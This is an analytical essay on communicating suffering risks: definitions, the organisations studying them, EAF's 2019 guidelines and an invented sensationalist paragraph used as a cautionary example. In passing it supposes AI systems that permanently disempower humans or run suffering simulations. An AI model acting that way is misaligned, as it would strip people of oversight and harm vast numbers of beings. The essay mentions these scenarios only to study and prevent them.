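# How advocates present suffering risks: avoiding alienation, despair and sensationalism

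## Suffering risks and three ways of presenting them badly

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Since about 2013 a small number of researchers have studied how such outcomes might arise and how to prevent them. Most of this work began in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources. The researchers have also had to decide how to talk about their subject, which is hard because it involves extreme suffering, the distant future and kinds of mind that do not yet exist, and because it developed alongside moral views that many people reject.

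### What an s-risk is

Suppose a civilisation descended from ours settles many star systems and runs its industry on digital workers, meaning computer programs with minds. If these programs can suffer and nobody in charge cares, the sufferers could vastly outnumber the people and animals now alive, even if nobody wished them harm. Philosophers dispute whether a program could suffer at all, but large-scale indifference has a precedent. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni points to factory farming, noting that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970 and that the figure was about 70 billion by 2020.

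The digital workers are an example of what DiGiovanni calls an incidental s-risk, where suffering is a by-product of some other goal. Agential s-risks come from someone who intends the harm, such as a vengeful ruler with very powerful technology. In natural s-risks the suffering arises without any agent's doing, as it does among wild animals today, and a future civilisation fails to make its relief a priority. (Some authors set the threshold of scale by comparison with expected future suffering, not with Earth's past.)

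An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out, whereas an s-risk may come about while humanity survives and even thrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016), an early argument for working on s-risks, gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity would lose very little of its potential. But the unhappy beings would outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times over, and Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk. The two risks can also overlap, since an AI that wiped out humanity might go on to create minds that suffer.

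Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A better chance of survival means more tickets, some of them terrible. Work on s-risks tries to remove terrible tickets. Greater global stability plausibly serves both aims. Disaster shelters may not, because they help humanity survive a catastrophe but would also make bad futures more likely if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one may increase the risk of the other.

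### The values behind the concern

Many people who prioritize s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) includes in this family views based on duties and rights, views based on virtues such as compassion, and views on which suffering comes first in politics but not necessarily in private life. One of its examples is the philosopher Ohlsson's rule that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views are pluralistic, meaning that their adherents think other things matter morally too.

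Negative utilitarianism is one of these views. In its strong form, only suffering counts, and an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less total negative well-being. Weaker forms give happiness some weight, but much less. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart objected that, under this view, a ruler who had a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race would be obliged to use it. Philosophers have repeated the objection ever since. In *The world destruction argument* (2019), a reply to the objection, Knutsson remarks that its usual phrasing portrays the negative utilitarian as "a dangerous fanatic".

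Someone with a suffering-focused view needs two further beliefs to prioritize s-risks. The first is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the second is that preventing the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce suffering in that future. Someone who doubts either belief may well work on factory farming or human illness instead. Knutsson and Vinding list helping animals and the worst-off humans alongside reducing s-risks as causes that suffering-focused views support.

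People don't need a suffering-focused view to care about s-risks either. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally still thinks astronomical suffering would be terrible, and disagrees with suffering-focused people mainly about how it ranks among other dangers. Althaus and Gloor describe this disagreement with two ratios. The expected ratio is the amount of happiness a person predicts for each unit of suffering in the future. The normative exchange rate is the amount of happiness that would make up for a unit of suffering according to that person's values. Reducing extinction risk is good in expectation only if the expected ratio is higher than the exchange rate. Two people who both predict ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering will therefore disagree about whether survival is good in expectation if one has an exchange rate of 1 and the other has an exchange rate of 100.

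These values are therefore distinct from future pessimism, the belief that the long-term future will probably contain more bad than good. People concerned with s-risks need not share this forecast. Althaus and Gloor themselves expected more happiness than suffering, if the two are counted equally. They added that most of this expected happiness lies in a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be positive.

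### The organisations

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and in 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Two Swiss groups carried out its activities in 2015. They later became the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and FRI was EAF's research project. EAF also coordinated the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries until 2018. In 2019, EAF wrote guidelines for discussing s-risks and pessimism in public.

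In March 2020 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to the foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), the staff had come to find the old name confusing and rather grandiose for a small research group. They left "suffering" out of the new name because, in their experience, academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on near-term causes. They stated their focus on suffering in the tagline and mission statement instead.

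In the same year, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding set up a separate organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). CLR moved its operations into an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF stopped operating in 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) now introduce themselves differently. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the organization's work as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce s-risks". CRS starts with values. Its *Strategic Plan* opens with the belief that any attempt to do good should start from clarity about goals and values, and puts "suffering focus" at the top of its list.

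### Alienation, despair and sensationalism

A presentation of s-risks can go wrong in at least three ways, and the audience's reaction is the best guide to which one has occurred.

Alienated people reject the subject before weighing the case for it, because it seems strange or because of the values they see attached to it. Someone who has weighed the case and finds the probabilities too low is unconvinced rather than alienated, and may be perfectly reasonable. Digital minds and galactic settlement are enough to put some people off, and the values can do so too. Knutsson and Vinding complain that critics level the charge of favouring world destruction at far more suffering-focused views than it fits. A speaker who mentions suffering-focused ethics may therefore face an objection to a strict theory that the speaker does not hold. EAF had a milder problem with the word "suffering", which made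 academics think of the wrong kind of work. The evidence for this is feedback and staff experience, and EAF reported no test of different names on different audiences.

Listeners despair when they accept the danger but conclude that nobody can do anything about it. Sadness alone is not despair, since plenty of people are sad about a problem and work on it anyway. Althaus and Gloor warned that, for people trying to avert futures of vast suffering, contemplating that suffering regularly "is often demotivating and may result in depression", but they offered no data. The claim is plausible for a researcher who thinks about torture every week, but is less clearly relevant to a member of the public who watches one talk. The worry has lasted, however. One of the 2026 posts on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *How can we best reduce suffering?* page is a reply to the assumption that reducing suffering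 must be joyless.

Sensationalism means dwelling on the horror of an outcome in a way that misleads people about how likely it is or how well anyone understands it. Unlike alienation and despair, it can look like success, because the audience may be fascinated. A speaker can do it without saying anything false, for example by describing a torture scenario for ten minutes and adding that it "could" happen, which leaves people thinking it is much more likely than it is.

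S-risks are unusually easy to sensationalise because of how the argument about their probability works. Althaus and Gloor concede that each particular scenario may be improbable, but argue that the chance of at least one happening may still be fairly high. For example, if ten independent scenarios each had a 2 per cent chance (invented figures), the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. But a vivid description has to pick one scenario, and an audience that hears "18 per cent" alongside it will naturally take that as the chance of the scenario described, which is only 2 per cent. Severity raises a similar problem, because the worst s-risks make the most gripping stories but, in DiGiovanni's judgement, seem much less likely than human extinction.

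### How one text can fail in all three ways

The following paragraph is invented, though none of its ingredients is far-fetched.

> Extinction would be a mercy. Within a few decades a rogue superintelligence will fill the galaxy with trillions of digital minds, each in agony for what feels like a thousand years, with no death to end it. Governments have no plan, and by the time they notice it will be too late. Once you grasp that no amount of happiness could make up for even one such life, you will see that no other cause matters.

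The first and last sentences risk alienating readers because they tie the danger to a contested moral view, and "a mercy" will remind some readers of the ruler with the painless weapon. The third sentence risks causing despair because it rules out every remedy. The sensationalism is mostly in the second sentence, where "will" and "within a few decades" turn a speculative possibility into a forecast, and the thousand years of agony falsely suggest that somebody knows what these minds would be like.

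An editor could fix any one of these faults in a few minutes. Fixing all of them together is much harder.

To correct the sensationalism, an advocate would say that this is one speculative scenario among many, that it is probably unlikely, and that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. These caveats describe the odds accurately, but they give a reader who already found the topic odd three reasons to stop reading. They can also make a reader who continues despair, because a danger that nobody understands well sounds like one nobody can prevent.

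An advocate might instead start with despair and end by promising that research begun today can avert the catastrophe. This replaces one distortion with another, because it overstates how well anyone understands the remedy. DiGiovanni says that s-risks might be more solvable than other long-term problems, but immediately adds that this is unclear. Sceptical readers may also suspect that a confident promise is a fundraising pitch.

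The strangeness of suffering risks is perhaps the most tempting problem to fix, because familiar comparisons are easy to find. The blurb for Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* on the Center for Reducing Suffering's home page begins with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror*. These give newcomers a familiar reference point, but novelists and screenwriters chose their images for dramatic force, and the blurb has to turn at once to scenarios that are "both realistic and avoidable". Factory farming is a more sober comparison, and a real one. But it may antagonise readers who do not think of farmed animals as victims, and the industry's growth from 10 billion animals a year to 70 billion offers little encouragement to readers inclined to despair.

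Despite these conflicts, some presentations are better than others. "Will" should become "could" in any version, and the editor can cut "no other cause matters" without loss to anyone. It is harder to decide whether to keep the claim that no amount of happiness could make up for one such life. If the editor cuts it, the values will put off fewer readers, but readers will no longer learn why the author ranks s-risks above extinction.

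Whether that cut would be framing, omission or deception depends on distinctions that people often blur when they accuse advocates of spin. Framing is choosing which true features of a subject to put first, which words to use and what to leave in the background. Omission is leaving a true feature out altogether. Deception is trying to make the audience believe something the speaker thinks is false, through false statements or a misleading selection of true ones.

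EAF's choice of a new name in 2020 was an example of framing. EAF put its focus on suffering in the tagline rather than the name, and published its reason. Cutting the moral claim from the invented paragraph would be an omission. This could be harmless in a general introduction, which only has to explain what an s-risk is. It would be more serious in an appeal to a donor who is choosing between s-risks and preventing extinction. An omission becomes concealment when the missing fact would have changed the audience's decision, and this donor might well have decided differently on learning the author's exchange rate.

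## Stating the concern so that people with different values can accept it

Anyone presenting s-risks has to decide what to call them, how to define them and what to claim first. The researchers who introduced the term have revised their answers several times since 2016, partly because the early versions put off people who shared their interest in the long-term future but not their focus on suffering.

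The name "s-risk" echoes "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People who know "x-risk" pick up "s-risk" quickly, but it means nothing to anyone else. When the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) set up a grantmaking fund in late 2018, it considered the name "S-risk Fund". Staff explained in the comments under *Launching the EAF Fund* that they had expected this name to make fundraising harder among people new to these ideas, such as professional poker players. A reader replied that donors who don't understand the aim have little reason to choose this fund over another. EAF answered that it always told donors the fund focused on reducing suffering in the long-term future.

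### Changing definitions

In 2016 Althaus and Gloor wanted to separate s-risks from existential risks. They objected that Bostrom's definition put extinction and vast suffering in one category, although many value systems rank vast suffering as worse. Separating the two let people ask how good a future would be as well as whether there would be one. But the new category was so wide that it included 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, and many people would be delighted with that future.

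A reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's launch post for the fund made this objection. EAF had described the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)", and the reader thought the future in the example would be "a pretty amazing outcome". The reader also asked whether the fund considered human extinction fairly benign by comparison. One of the fund's managers said it did not. The manager personally held such a view, but said it would not affect grants because the fund avoided projects that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. EAF reworded the mission, and was already considering a narrower definition covering only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected future suffering.

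Unlike Althaus and Gloor, Daniel (2017) presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk in *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He defined them as risks of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017) used similar words in a journal article, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. This framing was good tactics because the audience already took existential risks seriously, and a comparison with Earth's past is easy to grasp.

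The classification is questionable, though. Daniel himself imagined a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might consider this humanity's full potential, and therefore an s-risk but not an existential risk. The comparison with Earth is also problematic. A reader of the institute's research agenda asked about a future in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets, each with about as much suffering as ours. With enough planets, this would be an s-risk, but the reader wasn't sure it would be unacceptable.

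In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote that they wanted to narrow the definition of s-risks to the outcomes with the highest expected badness, and that they expected to do so by the end of the year. CLR did publish a new definition, though apparently late. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisation was still using the old wording in December 2019, with a note that it might soon change. The announcement of the new definition uses the name "CLR", which dates from March 2020. It defined s-risks as risks of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significant meant "significant relative to expected future suffering". CLR added that only suffering that people can influence should count towards the expected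 total.

Lukas Gloor gave two reasons for the change in a 2022 comment on the same post. Under the old wording, a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still had occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, which seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia. Readers had often told CLR that this put them off. Gloor also worried that including such practically unimportant cases would make s-risks in general look unimportant. The headache case counts only if the definition omits "severe", as the version quoted in the post does. Daniel's definition, which specifies "severe suffering", excludes headaches but still covers 10²⁵ miserable beings in an otherwise wonderful future, so the objection to the EAF Fund would still apply.

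A commenter on the fund's launch post pointed out a problem with the new definition. Whether an event counts as an s-risk now depends on how likely other events are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would cause 10 units of suffering, and that the only other danger is a catastrophe of 1,000 units with a 1 per cent chance. The catastrophe contributes 10 units of expected suffering, so the war looks significant by comparison. If new evidence raises the chance of the catastrophe to 50 per cent, it contributes 500 units, and the war is only 2 per cent as large. The war may then stop being an s-risk although nothing about it has changed. Researchers can accept this because they use the definition to direct attention to the worst dangers, but it will probably baffle a newcomer who asks what an s-risk is.

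CLR has also put the new wording into older texts, including Althaus and Gloor's article. The article still gives the 10²⁵ example as an s-risk, but whether it counts as one under the new definition depends on how much suffering one already expects.

For donors, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) moved the technical definition to a footnote and described, in plainer words, scenarios in which a "significant fraction" of all future minds would be trapped in extreme misery and despair. This is probably the easiest of the wordings for people with other values to accept. It excludes futures in which one being in ten billion is unhappy or the suffering amounts to headaches, and hardly anyone would welcome a future that fits it. But whether a trillion miserable beings count depends on how many other minds exist, although each of the trillion suffers just as much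 either way. The narrower wording also describes something less likely, so an advocate who adopts it cannot reuse arguments about the probability of s-risks in the wide sense.

### The worst existential risks

In the subtitle of his talk, Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks, which is true by the definition he gave. He ranked risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each one), and defined s-risks as those with the largest possible scope and severity.

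The claim gets attention, but it can lead listeners to conclude that s-risks should come first. Daniel anticipated and rejected that conclusion, though people who saw only the title would have missed this. He set out what he called a flawed argument: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and therefore preventing them is the best thing to do. This argument considers only scope and severity, but a risk's probability, tractability (how much anyone can do about it) and neglectedness (how little others are doing) matter too. If s-risks had no chance of happening, there would be no point in working on them, however bad they were.

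In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) reported that the talk was well received on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk. The foundation offered this as evidence that its research was useful, but favourable comments on such a site are weak evidence of how other audiences would react. It also reported criticism that its research presentations were often too long and broad and might strike people as absurd. One reader of the talk had a similar complaint about Daniel's opening, which described an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. The reader had to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was, and by then had lost interest, mainly because of the reliance on fiction. The written version now opens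 with a definition.

### The common-ground argument

Daniel was speaking to people new to the subject, many of whom would not have shared his institute's focus on suffering. He offered them the common-ground argument, which goes as follows:

1. On every plausible value system, suffering is undesirable, other things equal.
2. So everyone has some reason to prevent suffering.
3. S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.
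4. So everyone has some reason to reduce s-risks, other things equal.

The claim that suffering is undesirable is a modest one, and s-risks involve enormous suffering by definition. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer may resist the claim in general but can accept it for innocent victims, such as the digital workers in a typical s-risk scenario. Some people may also doubt that they have reasons to help beings who do not yet exist, but an audience interested in the long-term future has mostly accepted such reasons already.

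Agreement that holds "other things equal" is fragile, because real interventions change other things. Daniel gave a toy example of an AI designed to shut down after a thousand years, which would prevent long-lasting s-risks but do little about extinction. The shutdown would also presumably end whatever good the AI was doing, so people who value that good may not want it. The manager who answered questions about the EAF Fund made the same point with a future that is utopian except for a small group who suffer from some problem. Nearly every value system favours a targeted solution to that problem, but very few favour preventing the suffering by preventing the utopia as well.

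When people on LessWrong discussed whether Daniel's talk was negative utilitarian, one participant answered that it wasn't specifically negative utilitarian. The participant argued that classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, would also think astronomical suffering terrible, and that people who aren't utilitarians could agree. The participant supported this by quoting Daniel's statement that all plausible value systems consider suffering undesirable.

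This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only negative utilitarians should worry about s-risks, but it doesn't explain why Daniel's institute had made s-risks its main focus when most people who consider them terrible had not. Daniel addresses this in the written version, in a passage updated in June 2019. He says that many people find it more important to ensure a flourishing future, whereas the institute is committed to suffering-focused ethics.

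### Where the agreement stops

People can accept the whole common-ground argument and still disagree about what to fund, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the long-term future has a 70 per cent chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 25 per cent chance of being empty because humanity has died out, with a value of 0. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance of an s-risk, with a value of −100*w*, where *w* is the extra weight that a person gives to suffering. Someone with *w* = 1 thinks the s-risk is as bad as the good future is good, while someone with *w* = 20 thinks it is twenty times as bad as that.

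A donor can fund one of two projects. Option A reduces the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. Those points are split between the good future and the s-risk in the same 70-to-5 ratio as before, so the chance of the good future rises by about 1.87 points and the chance of the s-risk by 0.13. The expected gain is 1.87 − 0.13*w*. Option B moves half a percentage point from the s-risk to the empty future, for an expected gain of 0.5*w*.

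| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.5 | A |
| about 2.9 | 1.47 | 1.47 | tie |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | B |
| 20 | −0.8 | 10 | B |

Everyone who gives suffering any weight prefers B to doing nothing, as the common-ground argument predicts. But a donor with *w* = 1 gets over three times as much value from A as from B. B ranks higher once the weight exceeds about 2.9, and above 14 A does more harm than good, because the extra s-risk outweighs the extra good futures. An advocate with *w* = 20 and a donor with *w* = 1 could agree that s-risks are terrible without noticing that the advocate would want A stopped.

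The donors' agreement on B also depends on how s-risk is defined. The calculation gives the s-risk a negative value, which fits CLR's 2022 definition. Suppose instead that the s-risk is the future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ beings who suffer just as intensely. Even at *w* = 20, the happiness outweighs the suffering by hundreds of millions to one, so both donors would consider it a disaster to replace that future with an empty one. A wide definition of s-risk therefore weakens the common-ground argument, because the easiest way to prevent some of the suffering might destroy far more of what other people value.

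Vollmer and colleagues noted in their guidelines that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, if one sets aside disagreements about values. The best case for prioritizing s-risks therefore rests on "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations". For discussions of near-term suffering, they also suggested saying that "everyone agrees suffering is bad", which they considered more cooperative and perhaps more convincing than naming suffering-focused views. That statement can support a claim that s-risks matter, but a request for money needs further argument.

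The organisations' appeals to donors usually state which further belief their conclusion depends on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) suggests three possible grounds for donating: significant credence in some form of suffering-focused ethics, a belief that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very positive futures, or a belief that the work is particularly neglected and reasonably tractable. The 2022 review gives a similar list. The Center for Reducing Suffering tells people to consider s-risks a top priority "especially" if they find them morally important or neglected in practice.

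### Giving s-risks priority without unusual values

The appeal to neglectedness and tractability is attractive because people can accept it without changing their values. In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation considered neglectedness a stronger reason for outsiders to donate than pessimism about the future. If few people work on a problem, the best opportunities may still be available, and a small sum could achieve a lot.

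The logic is sound. In the invented example, a donor with *w* = 1 should switch to B if the same money could move 1.73 points out of the s-risk, which is about three and a half times as much as before and roughly a third of the entire risk.

How plausible this is depends heavily on how likely s-risks are. If the s-risk had a probability of 0.5 per cent instead of 5, with the difference going to the good future, and option B still removed a tenth of it, B would gain only 0.05 at *w* = 1. Its cost-effectiveness would have to rise about fortyfold to match A. Otherwise, B would overtake A only at a weight of about 31. One LessWrong commenter guessed that s-risks were around 100 times less probable than the risks he compared them to, and that the available interventions were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together, these guesses imply a gap of about a thousandfold.

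Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because both could arise from technologies that AI safety researchers already take seriously. Superintelligent AI would provide the power, and artificial sentience would provide minds that could suffer. The suffering could be incidental, for example if an AI ran sentient simulations for research or people created sentient programs that had no way to complain. These are good reasons not to dismiss s-risks, but they don't establish that the probabilities are close. An s-risk from AI requires everything that makes AI dangerous in the first place, and also vast numbers of minds that can suffer, in bad conditions. DiGiovanni's estimate that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction seems easier to defend.

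The argument from tractability also has a gap. Althaus and Gloor compared creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering to hitting a bullseye, and suggested that avoiding very bad outcomes could be easier. That may be true, but a donor choosing between A and B isn't trying to create utopia. Preventing extinction also means avoiding a bad outcome, so the comparison doesn't show that B is easier than A.

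There is more direct evidence that s-risks are neglected. In 2017 Daniel knew of no other effective altruist organisation that explicitly focused on them, though he acknowledged that some AI safety research elsewhere was reducing them anyway. DiGiovanni points out that a problem is less neglected than it looks if people working towards other goals are also solving it. His example is political polarisation, which may contribute to s-risks and which many people try to reduce to improve government.

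The organisations' own finances suggest that neglect did not always make extra donations especially valuable. In late 2018 EAF told undecided donors that its improved funding was a reason to give elsewhere that year. By December 2019, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, its fund had made six grants worth $221,306 but had not managed to spend another $600,000, partly because it had failed to fill a grantmaking position. Money seems to have been less scarce at that point than people who could use it well. But at the end of 2022 the Center reported a funding shortfall. It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and staff were taking voluntary pay cuts. A donor who wants to rely on neglectedness therefore has to ask what an extra dollar would do this year, which can't be worked out from the number of s-risk organisations.

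Moral uncertainty also gives people who don't hold suffering-focused views a reason to take s-risks more seriously. DiGiovanni argues that someone unsure which moral view is right may do best to choose an action that many views consider good, even if few rank it first. In the original example, a donor who is 85 per cent confident in *w* = 1 and 15 per cent confident in *w* = 20 has an average weight of 3.85, which is enough to favour B. But averaging assumes that both moral views measure value in the same units, which is contestable, and it can give unlikely views enormous influence. Even a 1 per cent credence in a weight of 1,000 would be enough to favour B.

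Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. If humanity survives, people will have time to work out which values are right and act on them. DiGiovanni replies that survival may not preserve this option. Civilisations that spread through space before reflecting on their values could end up too far apart to coordinate, and AI systems that permanently disempower humans might cause s-risks while leaving nobody able to stop them. Protecting the chance to reflect would therefore take more than preventing extinction. How much of that extra work should address s-risks depends again on how likely they are and what anyone can do about them.

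## The 2019 guidelines on pessimism and negative utilitarianism

A donor who gives suffering enough extra weight may conclude that preventing extinction does more harm than good. Some readers could go further and decide that extinction would be welcome. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote guidelines to make that second conclusion less likely. They are the fullest written advice on discussing s-risks in public.

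Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus wrote the guidelines for EAF and its Foundational Research Institute (FRI). They produced a first version in March 2019, and the surviving text dates from 10 September. Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) gave matching advice to people who write mainly about existential risk. Beckstead was then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist work.

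Both documents came out of an effort to bring two groups of longtermists together. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people focused on existential risks and people focused on s-risks had collaborated little until 2018, although their philosophical views overlapped and both cared about AI. EAF asked the existential-risk group for feedback, and in response it moved from public moral advocacy to research on reducing s-risks and encouraged others to do the same. EAF was therefore already saying less about its values in public before it wrote guidelines for others.

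### What EAF asked writers to do

Vollmer and colleagues addressed effective altruists who focus on reducing suffering in the long-term future. They wanted them to follow the advice in all public communication, from social media posts and meetups to books and scholarly articles. They said they did not presume to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views. Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked at FRI, saw a version in July. He understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines were binding for people EAF employed or funded. He suspects that EAF softened the wording afterwards. When he asked whether the July text had contained advice to "strongly consider" citing certain works, EAF declined to answer. In the September text, most of the advice begins with "consider" or "we encourage you".

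It consists of four recommendations:

1. Minimise the chance that readers will contemplate causing extinction.
2. Discuss suffering-focused views in a balanced way.
3. Promote cooperation and compromise.
4. Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and use them only where the argument needs them.

To follow the first recommendation, writers should ask whether anyone, including people who hear a garbled version second-hand, could conclude that extinction or disrupting efforts to prevent it might be good. Vollmer and colleagues considered a text particularly risky if it praises acting on these ideas, suggests methods or draws attention to the option of destroying the world. They encouraged writers to reconsider publishing a text centred on these ideas. If readers might only infer them, writers should look for ways to make that less likely.

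Vollmer and colleagues generally advised writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks and leaving out "how the future could be bad overall". Someone planning an essay on whether space settlement would do more harm than good might instead write about how AI developers could keep a conflict between their systems from escalating. They expected the practical essay to do about as much good with fewer drawbacks, since many articles on the theoretical questions already existed.

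That argument is reasonable for one more essay but weaker for a whole field. The practical essay is useful to someone who already thinks s-risks deserve priority. Other readers need to know why they should rank s-risks above extinction, and they would have to rely on older articles, which contain no replies to newer objections. Researchers could still discuss these questions in privately shared documents, as EAF suggested, but this would not help the public.

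It is also hard to tell which texts make destruction "salient". In this passage Vollmer and colleagues link to Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument, apparently as an example, but the paper replies to critics who had been using the argument against negative utilitarians for sixty years. The criterion can therefore make a defence against the argument look as risky as the argument itself.

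The second recommendation, for people who still wanted to write about fundamental questions, was to "go beyond academic norms". Academic authors normally answer objections to the paper's argument, but Vollmer and colleagues wanted writers to include some of the best arguments against their whole position and, where appropriate, to mention that effective altruists widely accept these arguments. On values, they suggested citing Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, which argues that the future has astronomically great expected value if humanity may survive for millions of years or more. On the facts, they suggested pieces by Paul Christiano and Ben West on why the future might be good, and one by Carl Shulman on whether pain and pleasure need equal amounts of energy.

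The counterarguments would help almost any reader. Someone who reads only the claim that no happiness can make up for torture may not realise how many philosophers reject it, or why. The note about wide acceptance is less useful. Effective altruists can learn from it what their colleagues think, but for anyone else the views of a small, self-selected movement are poor evidence about ethics. Vollmer and colleagues did acknowledge that some of their suggested sources might not suit academic work.

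The 2019 guidelines limited the phrase "everyone agrees suffering is bad" to discussions of near-term suffering, where they also suggested talking about "quality of life". This is good advice for an article asking hospitals to give dying patients better pain relief. The case doesn't depend on how much happiness would compensate for the pain, so a paragraph on negative utilitarianism would only start an irrelevant argument. But if the article asked a hospital to spend its last million on pain relief instead of on extending lives, the phrase would not be enough. Everyone agrees that death is usually bad too, so readers would need to know how the writer compares suffering and death.

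On cooperation, Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to mention ideas such as moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Writers could also acknowledge that reducing extinction risks and ensuring a flourishing future are other ways to improve the long-term future. Vollmer and colleagues did not want anyone to lie or distort their views, and if a writer could not reconcile cooperation with honesty, honesty should take priority.

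### Why EAF wanted less talk of pessimism

The guidelines rest on a claim about three beliefs, which Vollmer and colleagues abbreviate as NNT:

- **Negative future:** the future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** one should always maximise expected value as one sees it, even against common-sense rules and the views of nearly everyone else.
- **Taking ideas seriously:** one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

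In EAF's view, people who take ideas seriously, accept naive unilateralism and hold a negative forecast of the future are particularly likely to do harm, including through violence. Vollmer and colleagues did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which they considered a core part of effective altruism. They already argued against naive unilateralism but expected some people to adopt it regardless, so they proposed to advocate the negative forecast less.

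The guidelines gave reasons that should appeal to people with different values. Promoting the combination would be uncooperative towards those who want the best possible future for humanity. It would also be bad for people who care only about suffering, because attempts to bring about extinction would very likely fail or backfire and plausibly lead to more suffering. Even suspicion of such aims could damage s-risk researchers' reputation, shut them out of work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and make it harder to recruit staff or attract donors.

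EAF expected careful communication to bring regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior researchers, and better access to large donors and the movement's most talented people. Vollmer and colleagues thought many of the recommendations were worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

### Would saying less help?

The three beliefs are plausibly more dangerous together than apart. A pessimist who respects common-sense rules, for example, may simply donate to an animal charity. But the concern about combining the beliefs was a judgement about psychology, and Vollmer and colleagues said they knew of no specific cases of wrongful aggression. They also acknowledged that holding all three does not necessarily lead to harm.

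A bigger problem is that the "negative future" belief combines a forecast with a moral judgement. Someone who gives suffering enough weight relative to happiness will hold it even if they expect far more happiness than suffering, and the guidelines described most suffering-focused researchers as optimistic about the facts. For these researchers, advocating pessimism less would largely mean saying less about their ethics. Vollmer and colleagues said in a footnote that they took no position on whether moral advocacy in general was uncooperative, but their advice still affects it.

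Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people read about s-risks, of whom 30 per cent accept the negative forecast, 2 per cent are naive unilateralists and 20 per cent take ideas very literally. If these traits are independent, 12 readers have all three. Halving the share of either pessimists or naive unilateralists would reduce this to 6. Reducing naive unilateralism looks better, because EAF considered it a mistake, whereas a pessimist may be right.

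Now suppose a candid essay persuades more people of pessimism, raising the share to 40 per cent, but also explains why nobody should act on it unilaterally, which halves naive unilateralism to 1 per cent. That leaves 8 readers with all three beliefs, down from 12. An essay that taught the same restraint without spreading pessimism would leave only 6. So EAF's advice is right if writers can teach restraint equally well without discussing pessimism.

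Both sets of guidelines include the unilateralist's curse as a general argument for restraint. If ten people can each take some harmful action, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. This gives both optimists and pessimists a reason to defer to others. But a committed pessimist might be moved most by the argument that attempts to cause extinction would backfire and increase suffering. It is hard to make that argument in public without bringing up the option that EAF wanted to keep out of readers' minds.

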